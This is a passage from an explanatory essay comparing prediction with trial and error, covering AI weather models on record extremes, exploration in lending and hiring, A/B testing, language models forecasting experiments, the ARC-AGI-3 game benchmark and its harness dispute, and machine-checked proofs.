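HRES predicted too many heat records, while the learned models predicted too few. HRES does better on a score that leaves out false alarms. The learned models do better on squared error, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When the researchers separated these biases from the information in the forecasts, they found roughly the same amount of information in all four models' forecasts, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's. The most useful model therefore depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. For example, a city that can open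 cooling centres cheaply should prefer the model that misses fewer heatwaves.

In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers converted each single forecast into probabilities by the same statistical method before scoring it (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). GraphCast and FuXi then scored better than HRES on most kinds of extreme weather, including records. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same days they scored, so the scores show how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

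### Ensembles against an ensemble

Newer learned models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They defined records using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2021 and scored every day with the formula above.

For forecasts two days ahead, the four learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold. Results for wind were weaker. At two days, three of the models were 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble on winds far beyond the record.

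The advantage for heat grew as the researchers moved the threshold further above the old record. When the threshold was two standard deviations of that month's yearly highs above the record, the learned ensembles scored 55% to 62% better at two days. Almost all of that advantage came from days that didn't reach the threshold, so it isn't strong evidence of extrapolation. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and lost points for the false alarms. When such heat did occur, three of the four learned ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. However, only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were that extreme, and neighbouring places may have shared the same heatwave.

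Record cold gives better evidence of extrapolation. There were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, and all four learned ensembles did better on them than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2, one of the four, had an average error score about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and a full-sized version of GenCast on heat in 2022, using a finer grid. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts statistically before publishing them, but this correction improved the ensemble's score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected ensemble, so a forecaster who relied on it would have had no warning of them. For WeatherNext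 2, the share was 9% to 17%.

### Two versions of the truth

To score a forecast, researchers need to know what the weather was, but most grid cells have no thermometer. Many studies use ERA5 instead, and others use the operational analysis, the European Centre's estimate of the starting conditions for its own forecasts. The two often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

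Van Velthoven and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on the single-forecast models in 2020. They picked out the records in ERA5 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each source.

| Van Velthoven and colleagues, typical error on record days | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
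|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES goes from worst to best on the same forecasts and days. Each model tends to match the data it came from. HRES starts from the operational analysis, while the learned models were trained on ERA5. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored HRES against the operational analysis and the learned models against ERA5. This avoids penalising a model for differences between the two sources, but it means the models were tested on different records. The team also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the operational analysis, using the same records from that analysis, and HRES still did best.

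The results for ensembles also depend on the reference. Against the operational analysis, three of the four learned ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study generally lost their advantage for heat just beyond the record, though they mostly regained it further out. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adapted to the operational analysis, did well. In Wessel and colleagues' study, the two adapted models largely lost their advantage when ERA5 was the reference.

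Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more neutral check, although both reconstructions use station measurements too. WeatherNext 2 predicted heat records 10% better than the physics-based ensemble 72 hours ahead and 19% better 84 hours ahead. GenCast was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that the advantage for heat is real, though it covers only one year.

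### Location and strength

The table shows HRES ahead for wind whichever reference the researchers used. Selecting record days favours HRES here as well, but other evidence also suggests that learned models have trouble with peak winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. They all forecast the same storms, so the selection of strong cyclones can't easily explain the difference.

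A cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022 shows the same division. Temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, learned models predicted the front's timing and location three to four days ahead better than the physics-based models in use, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models didn't reproduce how abruptly the temperature dropped. The researchers who studied the front suspect that these models gave it the speed typical of past fronts, which happened to be the right speed for this one.

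### Why the review still favours physics

Messori and colleagues searched the literature on 30 October 2026 and reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. They conclude that learned models are often better at forecasting extremes that resemble the training data, especially temperature extremes, but that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking events.

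This conclusion rests on the handful of the 73 papers that deal with records, and Zhang and colleagues' is the only systematic global test among them. Almost all the evidence on records concerns models that give a single forecast. The review left out preprints, including the October studies of ensembles, so it fairly summarizes what journals had published but is weak evidence about the newest models. Physics World reports that Zhang and Engelke's team is now testing learned ensembles as well.

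The review also found that combining the two methods brings some of the largest and most consistent gains. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model that can't be trusted alone may still help. The researchers trained a learned model on 100 years of weather from a simplified physics-based climate simulator, then used it to estimate how often extreme heatwaves occur in that simulated climate. They knew the correct frequencies from 50,000 further simulations. Alone, the learned model got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. But its forecasts could identify which simulations were heading towards a heatwave well enough to guide the physics-based simulator. The researchers used them to decide which of 400 physics-based simulations to copy and which to stop, and obtained accurate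 frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years.

### From weather to other decisions

The selection effect applies wherever people judge predictions only by extreme outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 firms a 10% chance of default, and 100 of them default. The model's probabilities were exactly right, but a lender that reviews only the failed loans will find 100 firms that the model rated as fairly safe. Investors make the same mistake when they judge a model only by the famous start-ups it rated poorly. The remedy is to score the model's probabilities for every firm.

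The good results for heat and cold are harder to apply to lending. The air obeys the same physical laws in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones, as do the materials whose energies models predicted, but a change in the law on carbon credits could alter a kelp farm's chance of repaying a loan. Weather models also receive detailed measurements of the present atmosphere, including much of what is unusual about it, while a loan application may leave out the facts that will decide the farm's future.

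Forecasters can also use thousands of new records every year to find and correct a model's errors, and their predictions don't affect the weather. A lender gets no such feedback on the firms it refuses, and when it lends, the size and terms of the loan help determine whether the firm survives.

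## Why some decisions need trial and error

If the lender turns the kelp farm down, it will never find out whether the farm would have repaid the loan, so it will know no more about kelp farms when the next one applies.

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its result, even though another action has a higher expected immediate return. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on present information. Both require predicting what each action would bring. Suppose a loan officer is choosing between a kelp farm and a bakery. If she lends to the kelp farm because she expects more profit from it, she is exploiting. If she expects slightly less profit from it but lends anyway to learn about kelp farms, she is exploring.

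### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 firms without a trading history have applied to the lender over the years. Its officers refused 950 and lent to 50 that had impressed them in person, and 45 of those repaid. A model fitted to the files will give firms without a trading history a 10% chance of default. The 950 refused firms might have defaulted at the same rate or at three times that rate, and the lender cannot tell which from its files.

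*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) lists loan approval among the decisions with this gap, along with hiring, university admissions and research funding. It describes two common shortcuts in hiring software. Some developers train a model to predict whom recruiters will pick, and others count every rejected applicant as a failure. Both shortcuts treat the earlier decision as if it were the outcome, so a lender that used either one would train a model to repeat its loan officers' refusals.

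The gap also keeps the lender from noticing when the model overestimates risk. If the model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, the lender grants the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model. But if it overestimates the risk of lending to kelp farms, the lender refuses them and never sees whether they would have repaid. Updating the model monthly with new results doesn't help, because none of those results come from kelp farms.

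### When a trial pays

Suppose a familiar kind of loan earns the lender an average of £600. A new kind has a 30% chance of earning an average of £900 and a 70% chance of earning an average of £300. The best prediction for the new kind is 0.3 × £900 + 0.7 × £300 = £480, which is less than £600. A lender that always follows the best prediction will never make the new kind of loan, even if its true average is £900.

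Suppose ten trial loans would settle which figure is right. They would bring in an expected 10 × £480 = £4,800. The lender would then make whichever kind of loan is better, for an expected 0.3 × £900 + 0.7 × £600 = £690 per loan. Over 100 loans, trying the new kind would bring in an expected £4,800 + 90 × £690 = £66,900, compared with £60,000 from making only the familiar kind.

The ten trials cost £1,200 in expected profit, and each later loan earns £90 more on average. The lender needs 14 later loans to recover the cost, so the trials are worthwhile only if it will make at least 24 loans, including the trials.

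The gain comes from the lender being uncertain and free to stop. If the lender knew that the new kind earned exactly £480, ten trials would lose £1,200. Even with that uncertainty, trying has a 70% chance of leaving the lender £3,000 worse off over the 100 loans, and a 30% chance of leaving it £30,000 better off. An officer whose manager judges her by how her unusual loans turn out therefore has good reason to avoid them.

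Ten trial loans would seldom settle the question in real lending. If a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default costs £6,000, an average profit of £900 per loan corresponds to a default rate of about 1.4%, and £300 to a rate of 10%. Even at 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten loans defaults. If the lender needed 50 trials, trying would be profitable only if it had at least 117 loans ahead of it, which would require enough kelp farms to apply.

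### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who settles on one machine too early may be stuck with a poor one, but testing the others for too long wastes plays on machines that are clearly worse. Trying other machines is worth more when many plays remain, when the gambler knows little about them, or when the payouts change over time.

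One standard rule is the upper confidence bound. It gives each option the score

estimated return + *α* × uncertainty of the estimate,

and picks the highest score. The number *α* sets how much weight the rule puts on exploring. Suppose *α* is 1.96, and the lender estimates that bakery loans earn £600 with a standard error of £10 and kelp loans £480 with a standard error of £200. The scores are about £620 and £872, so the rule picks a kelp farm. If several trials then lower the kelp estimate to £320 and its standard error to £100, the score drops to £516 and the rule returns to bakeries.

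This rule gives a case more points for being unlike the training examples, which is normally a reason for caution. It doesn't account for how bad a failure could be, so it suits decisions about small loans better than decisions about new drugs.

### Screening résumés

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. Only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

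The researchers built two models with the same initial predictions, based on people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The models then selected from almost 40,000 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, and were updated as results came in. One model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while the other used an upper confidence bound, which gave a bonus to applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data.

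| Li and colleagues | Recruiters | Predicting model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants who would be hired (estimate for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters, whose preferences among interviewed applicants had almost no relation to who got hired. The exploring model did slightly worse than the predicting one, probably because it used some interviews to learn about unusual candidates. Exploring led the model to select kinds of people whom the company had seldom interviewed, but the study doesn't show that it improves results within 16 months. In theory, exploring should give better results in the long run, especially if the applicants change, and the working-paper version (2020) reports that exploring models learned more effectively about simulated changes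 of this kind.

These results come from old records, which lack outcomes for applicants who weren't interviewed. If the exploring model wanted to interview 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five, it could learn from just those five. The researchers estimated how the others would have done from similar people who were interviewed. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had screened out weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. The company had assigned applicants to strict or lenient recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no such insight. A live trial would be stronger evidence, and being hired is an imperfect measure of how well someone does the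 job.

### How often experiments succeed

Website owners can try out changes cheaply with A/B tests, in which software shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and compares what they do. Several companies have disclosed how often the new version helps. Most of the rates below come from a list by GrowthBook, which sells testing software. The others come from Spotify's *Beyond Winning* and an interview, published by the vendor AB Tasty, with Ron Kohavi, who used to run experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb.

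| Where the tests took place | Tests in which the change helped |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% |
| Spotify, the two divisions that run most tests | 12% |
| Booking.com | 10% |
| Google Ads | 10% |
| Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

These rates are rough. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer warn in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) that companies may count successes differently. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) presents the Netflix figure as what Netflix believes about its own ideas.

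The rates suggest that people who know a product well are poor at predicting which changes will improve it, though companies don't expect every change to be an improvement. Spotify runs many tests only to check that a technical update does no harm. It counts 64% of its experiments as informative, because learning that a change is harmful or makes no difference also helps a team decide.

A few large successes can make up for many failures. Spotify describes a test at Bing in which one variation raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Nobody had realised before the test how valuable the idea was.

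Some apparent successes are also false. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 ideas really help, and its tests detect 80% of the good ideas but wrongly show an improvement for 2.5% of the others. The company will find eight real improvements and about two false ones, so 22% of its apparent successes will be false. The share is much higher for small tests. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one, an apparent gain of 337%. They calculate that an apparent success in such a small test would be false 63% of the time, even at a company where a third of ideas work.

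Reliable tests need a lot of visitors. If *p* is the share of visitors who buy and *d* is the change worth detecting, a common rule of thumb is to use about 16 · *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² visitors per version. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.25%, a site needs about 122,000 visitors for each version. Testing two versions therefore takes 24 days for a site with 10,000 visitors a day, or eight months for one with 1,000.

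Even large companies run short of visitors for their experiments. In one year, 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments on the home screen of its mobile app. Spotify also points out that AI tools let teams attempt more changes, which makes it more likely that some harmful ones will go unnoticed.

### Predicting an experiment instead of running it

A model that could predict the results of experiments would make some of them unnecessary. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that language models predicted the results of 276 experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy, but did worse on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments came from well-known publications, some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

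In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) guarded against this by using only results that came out after each model's training data ended. She gave six language models the plans economists had registered for their studies and asked how large the effects would be. The models had no web access.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. The model's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the mean effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Where she could remove the random noise in the experiments, the typical effect was about 0.20 standard deviations and the model's typical error was about 0.12. The forecasts are therefore informative but leave much of the effect unexplained.

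The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so researchers could reserve experiments for the questions with the least certain forecasts. However, well-described studies are overrepresented in the sample, which covers only outcomes that the papers reported and that Vivalt could match to the plans. She also didn't test people on the same questions.

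Evidence on website tests is less consistent, and much of it comes from Squoosh, a company that sells simulated shoppers. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a general-purpose Google model tried to predict the winners of 330 past tests from screenshots. The new version had won about 76% of these tests, so Dooskin corrected the scores for chance agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.14. On the tests with statistically significant results, it scored 0.11, which could be due to chance. A more expensive model did no better, and 15 human experts tended to agree with each other but did no better than chance at picking winners.

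Dooskin found that the model's most confident predictions looked better at first. But on 109 further tests, it made 33 such predictions and got 76% of them right, while always picking the new version would have been right 94% of the time.

Five months later the company published much better results for its own model, trained on records of how people browse. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) had the model simulate 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. It correctly predicted whether the new version would win, lose or leave the test inconclusive in 84% of 318 past tests. Three general-purpose models scored between 51% and 62%, and always predicting a win would have scored 43%.

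If these results hold elsewhere, the model could save a lot of testing. It favoured the new version in 126 tests, and 118 of those versions won. A team that ran only those tests would have done 60% less testing and still found 86% of the winners. But Squoosh was testing its own product on private data, and the researchers don't know how many of the websites also appear in the model's training data. Winners were also common in this collection. If only 10% of ideas worked and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 68% of the versions it favoured would win, instead of 94%.

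A team that tests only the ideas the model ranks highest would also have the same gap as the lender, because it would never learn which of the rejected ideas would have worked. Pasula and colleagues recommend exploring by also testing some ideas from outside the shortlist.

Simulated shoppers can seem lifelike without reacting to changes as real ones do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. A simulation might correctly show 5% of visitors buying something and still be wrong about whether a larger button would raise that share.

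### A speed limit on AI

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the need for trial and error will slow AI's effect on the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares two systems that improve through practice. AlphaZero, a program for games such as chess, surpassed human players after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which provides better data. Their progress took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand the driving faster.

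Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of other important tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so models may have to learn on the job in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share. To go beyond what people already know in fields such as medicine or economic policy, AI will probably need experiments on people, which societies are unlikely to let expand rapidly. They conclude that the large economic effects will take decades.

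Tests on old records can't replace experience. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool relied partly on suspicions doctors already had.

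Some trials are quick. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof in seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this by limiting their claim to consequential tasks that are hard to simulate. The overall effect then depends on how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

Better predictions can also reduce the number of trials needed. Vivalt's results suggest that models can already help choose which experiments to run, although each experiment still takes as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In contests so far, the best systems roughly match the best people, which is consistent with that prediction. But an inexpensive forecast is still useful if it is better than the guess a decision-maker would otherwise make.

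Another objection is that lessons spread faster between machines than between people. A new human driver has to learn from scratch, while a company can copy what its software learned in one car to the whole fleet. Two decades of learning could therefore lead to a sudden expansion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people and organisations still need time to change how they work, which is a separate bottleneck.

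Some of the essay's evidence doesn't hold for every industry. The essay reports that organisations mostly use decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression, to make decisions about individuals. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the most common kind of model was gradient boosting, which is newer and more complex, although the survey covered all uses of AI in finance, not just decisions about individuals. The mechanism in the essay is sound, but it doesn't by itself imply that the process takes decades, because the time needed depends on how many trials a task requires and how long each one takes.

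### What sets the pace

The longer a result takes, the fewer times a decision-maker can use one trial to improve the next. A website owner whose tests last three weeks can run about 17 in a row each year. A lender that waits two years to learn whether a borrower will repay gets five rounds in a decade. It could make ten loans to kelp businesses at once and have all the results after two years, but it couldn't use the first result to improve the terms of the tenth. Early signs such as late payments shorten the wait but can mislead, since a firm may pay on time for a year and then fail.

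The cost of each trial determines how many the lender can afford. Lending £5,000 instead of £50,000 limits the loss, but the lender may learn little from a small loan about how a farm would handle a large one. When a failed trial would harm other people, as in medicine, the decision-maker may have no right to run it.

Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. A website owner can restore the old page within minutes. A lender can't recover money that a failed farm has spent on boats, but it can pay out the loan in stages and stop when something goes wrong. A mistake that bankrupts the lender would leave it unable to use what it had learned. If each trial carried a 1% chance of bankruptcy, the risk over ten trials would be almost 10%.

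Exploration is useful only if a later decision can use the result. A family firm deciding whether to sell itself can't make up for a mistake over a series of later sales. It can study other firms' sales and ask for offers, but it has to choose using the best prediction it can get, even if that prediction is poor.

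## Whether models can do the trial and error themselves

A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. If the loan officer enters the kelp farm's details in January and again in June, she gets the same answer, even if a similar farm has failed in between. The same kind of model can also be part of a system that acts. After each action, the system records what it did and what happened, then gives the full record to the model before choosing the next action. By the tenth action, the model's input includes the results of the first nine, even if its adjustable numbers never change.

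Felin and Sako's argument holds only if nobody can automate experiments that create new data. The output of a system that runs its own trials is still a function of past data, but some of that data is minutes old and comes from those trials. Researchers have to test whether the system chooses informative trials and draws the right conclusions from them.

Suppose one of 32 equally likely rules governs a machine. An agent that checks the rules one at a time needs about 16 tests on average, but it needs five if each test rules out half of the remaining rules. To find such tests, the agent has to work out what each rule would imply.

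### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that directly tests whether models can learn by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop, created it and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

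The designers designed the games so that random play should almost never succeed beyond the introductory levels. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could be included only if at least two of them finished it. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

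The score for a level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished the level. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the person. In the example of the 32 rules, an agent that checks them one at a time would score about 10% against a person who halves them.

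Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first two levels and gets stuck on the third scores 3/15, or 20%. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model loses no points for the time it spends reasoning before each move, so the score measures how well it uses its trials.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

A preview competition in 2025 used only a few games. The winning program, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% by predicting which actions would change the picture and trying as many of them as it could. When the full set came out in March 2026, general-purpose language models all scored below 1%. That month, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from the preview that even systems good at static puzzles could not learn on their own.

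The next models did no better. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation staff reviewed 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did nearby but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives official results on private games. The Foundation's standard harness (the software around the model) is the same for every model, while a provider's adapter uses features that the model's developer offers its customers. The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on results the Foundation released on 4 December.

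| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
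| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an average reduction of 51.7% per level. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. This is much closer to halving the possibilities than to trying them one by one. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this approach. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of how the world works, and he considers the robustness of Astra's ability to build them the key unknown.

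Claims from early 2026 that models can't learn an unfamiliar game by playing it are therefore out of date. What else the scores show depends on how much the harness contributed to them and how unfamiliar the games really were.

### The dispute over harnesses

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. A loan officer would have a similar problem if she kept a list of her trial loans but forgot every evening why she had made them.

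OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison isn't fair, because official scores come from harder, private games.

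The Foundation had a good reason to distrust special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, up from 0% without it, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can contain its designers' solutions, so the score partly measures the designers' ability.

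Keeping a model's notes is different because it gives no hint about any game. Chollet accepted this distinction in his response to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less even.

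Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was 3.66 times as fast with the adapter.

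This shows that memory matters a lot, but the title of Constantin's article is too strong. The two settings that OpenAI tried in July do essentially what the adapter does, and they brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on easier games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was much better at this task, and the adapter let it use more of its ability. Constantin is right that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% uses a different harness for each score and exaggerates how much the model improved.

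The score with the adapter is more useful for deciding whether to use such a system, because nobody would switch off its memory in real work, and a system that can't look up earlier results will repeat mistakes. The standard harness is better for comparing models, although it may still handicap some more than others. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score with its own adapter. Faisal also reports that the Foundation's best paper prize went to Alexis Fox and colleagues for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code.

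### Practice on similar puzzles

A game is more familiar to a model that has practised on thousands of games like it. This seems to have happened with the Foundation's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. Both contain static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They were meant to resist memorising, and people often cited low scores on them as evidence that models can't handle novelty, as Felin and Sako's 2025 column did.

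Those puzzles are now largely solved. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The top score in the Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The teams' programs had to run without internet access.

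The Foundation suspects that large commercial models have improved partly through practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, the invented puzzles may be so numerous and varied that a private one closely resembles several of them. The Foundation's evidence is that a Google model referred to colours by the numbers used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much that raised its score.

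ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but developers could still invent games in the same style. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public, and that Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

Witness, a test that Guanghan Ning keeps private, also consists of interactive puzzle games and gives some independent evidence. Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests that it recognised the game instead of learning it by experiment. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

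Ning thought this pattern fitted training on one genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, replied that one bad result might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games though it was far behind overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broader but smaller. Both explanations are probably partly right. We can't tell from one model's Witness results how much practice contributed to Astra's later, much higher score.

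Practice is legitimate if the practice cases resemble the user's cases. A lender could train a system on thousands of invented businesses, and it might then do better with real ones it had never seen. But the invented businesses would have to succeed and fail for realistic reasons. Unlike a game designer, who decides the rules, the lender can't decide what makes a kelp farm fail.

### Proofs with an automatic checker

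Mathematics has become the clearest example of successful trial and error by models outside games. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. A model can then propose a step, have it checked immediately, and try another if the checker rejects it, with only computing time lost.

As in programming, automatic checking makes even a low success rate useful. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

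1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1% and 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99%. Without a checker, the mathematician would have to read through 5,000 candidate proofs to find the about five that were correct. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model can learn from its failures or repeat the same mistake.

The results far exceed what most people expected a year or two ago. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The checker accepted both versions because it tests only whether a proof is valid. The same month, a research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers,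 on the third day of a run.

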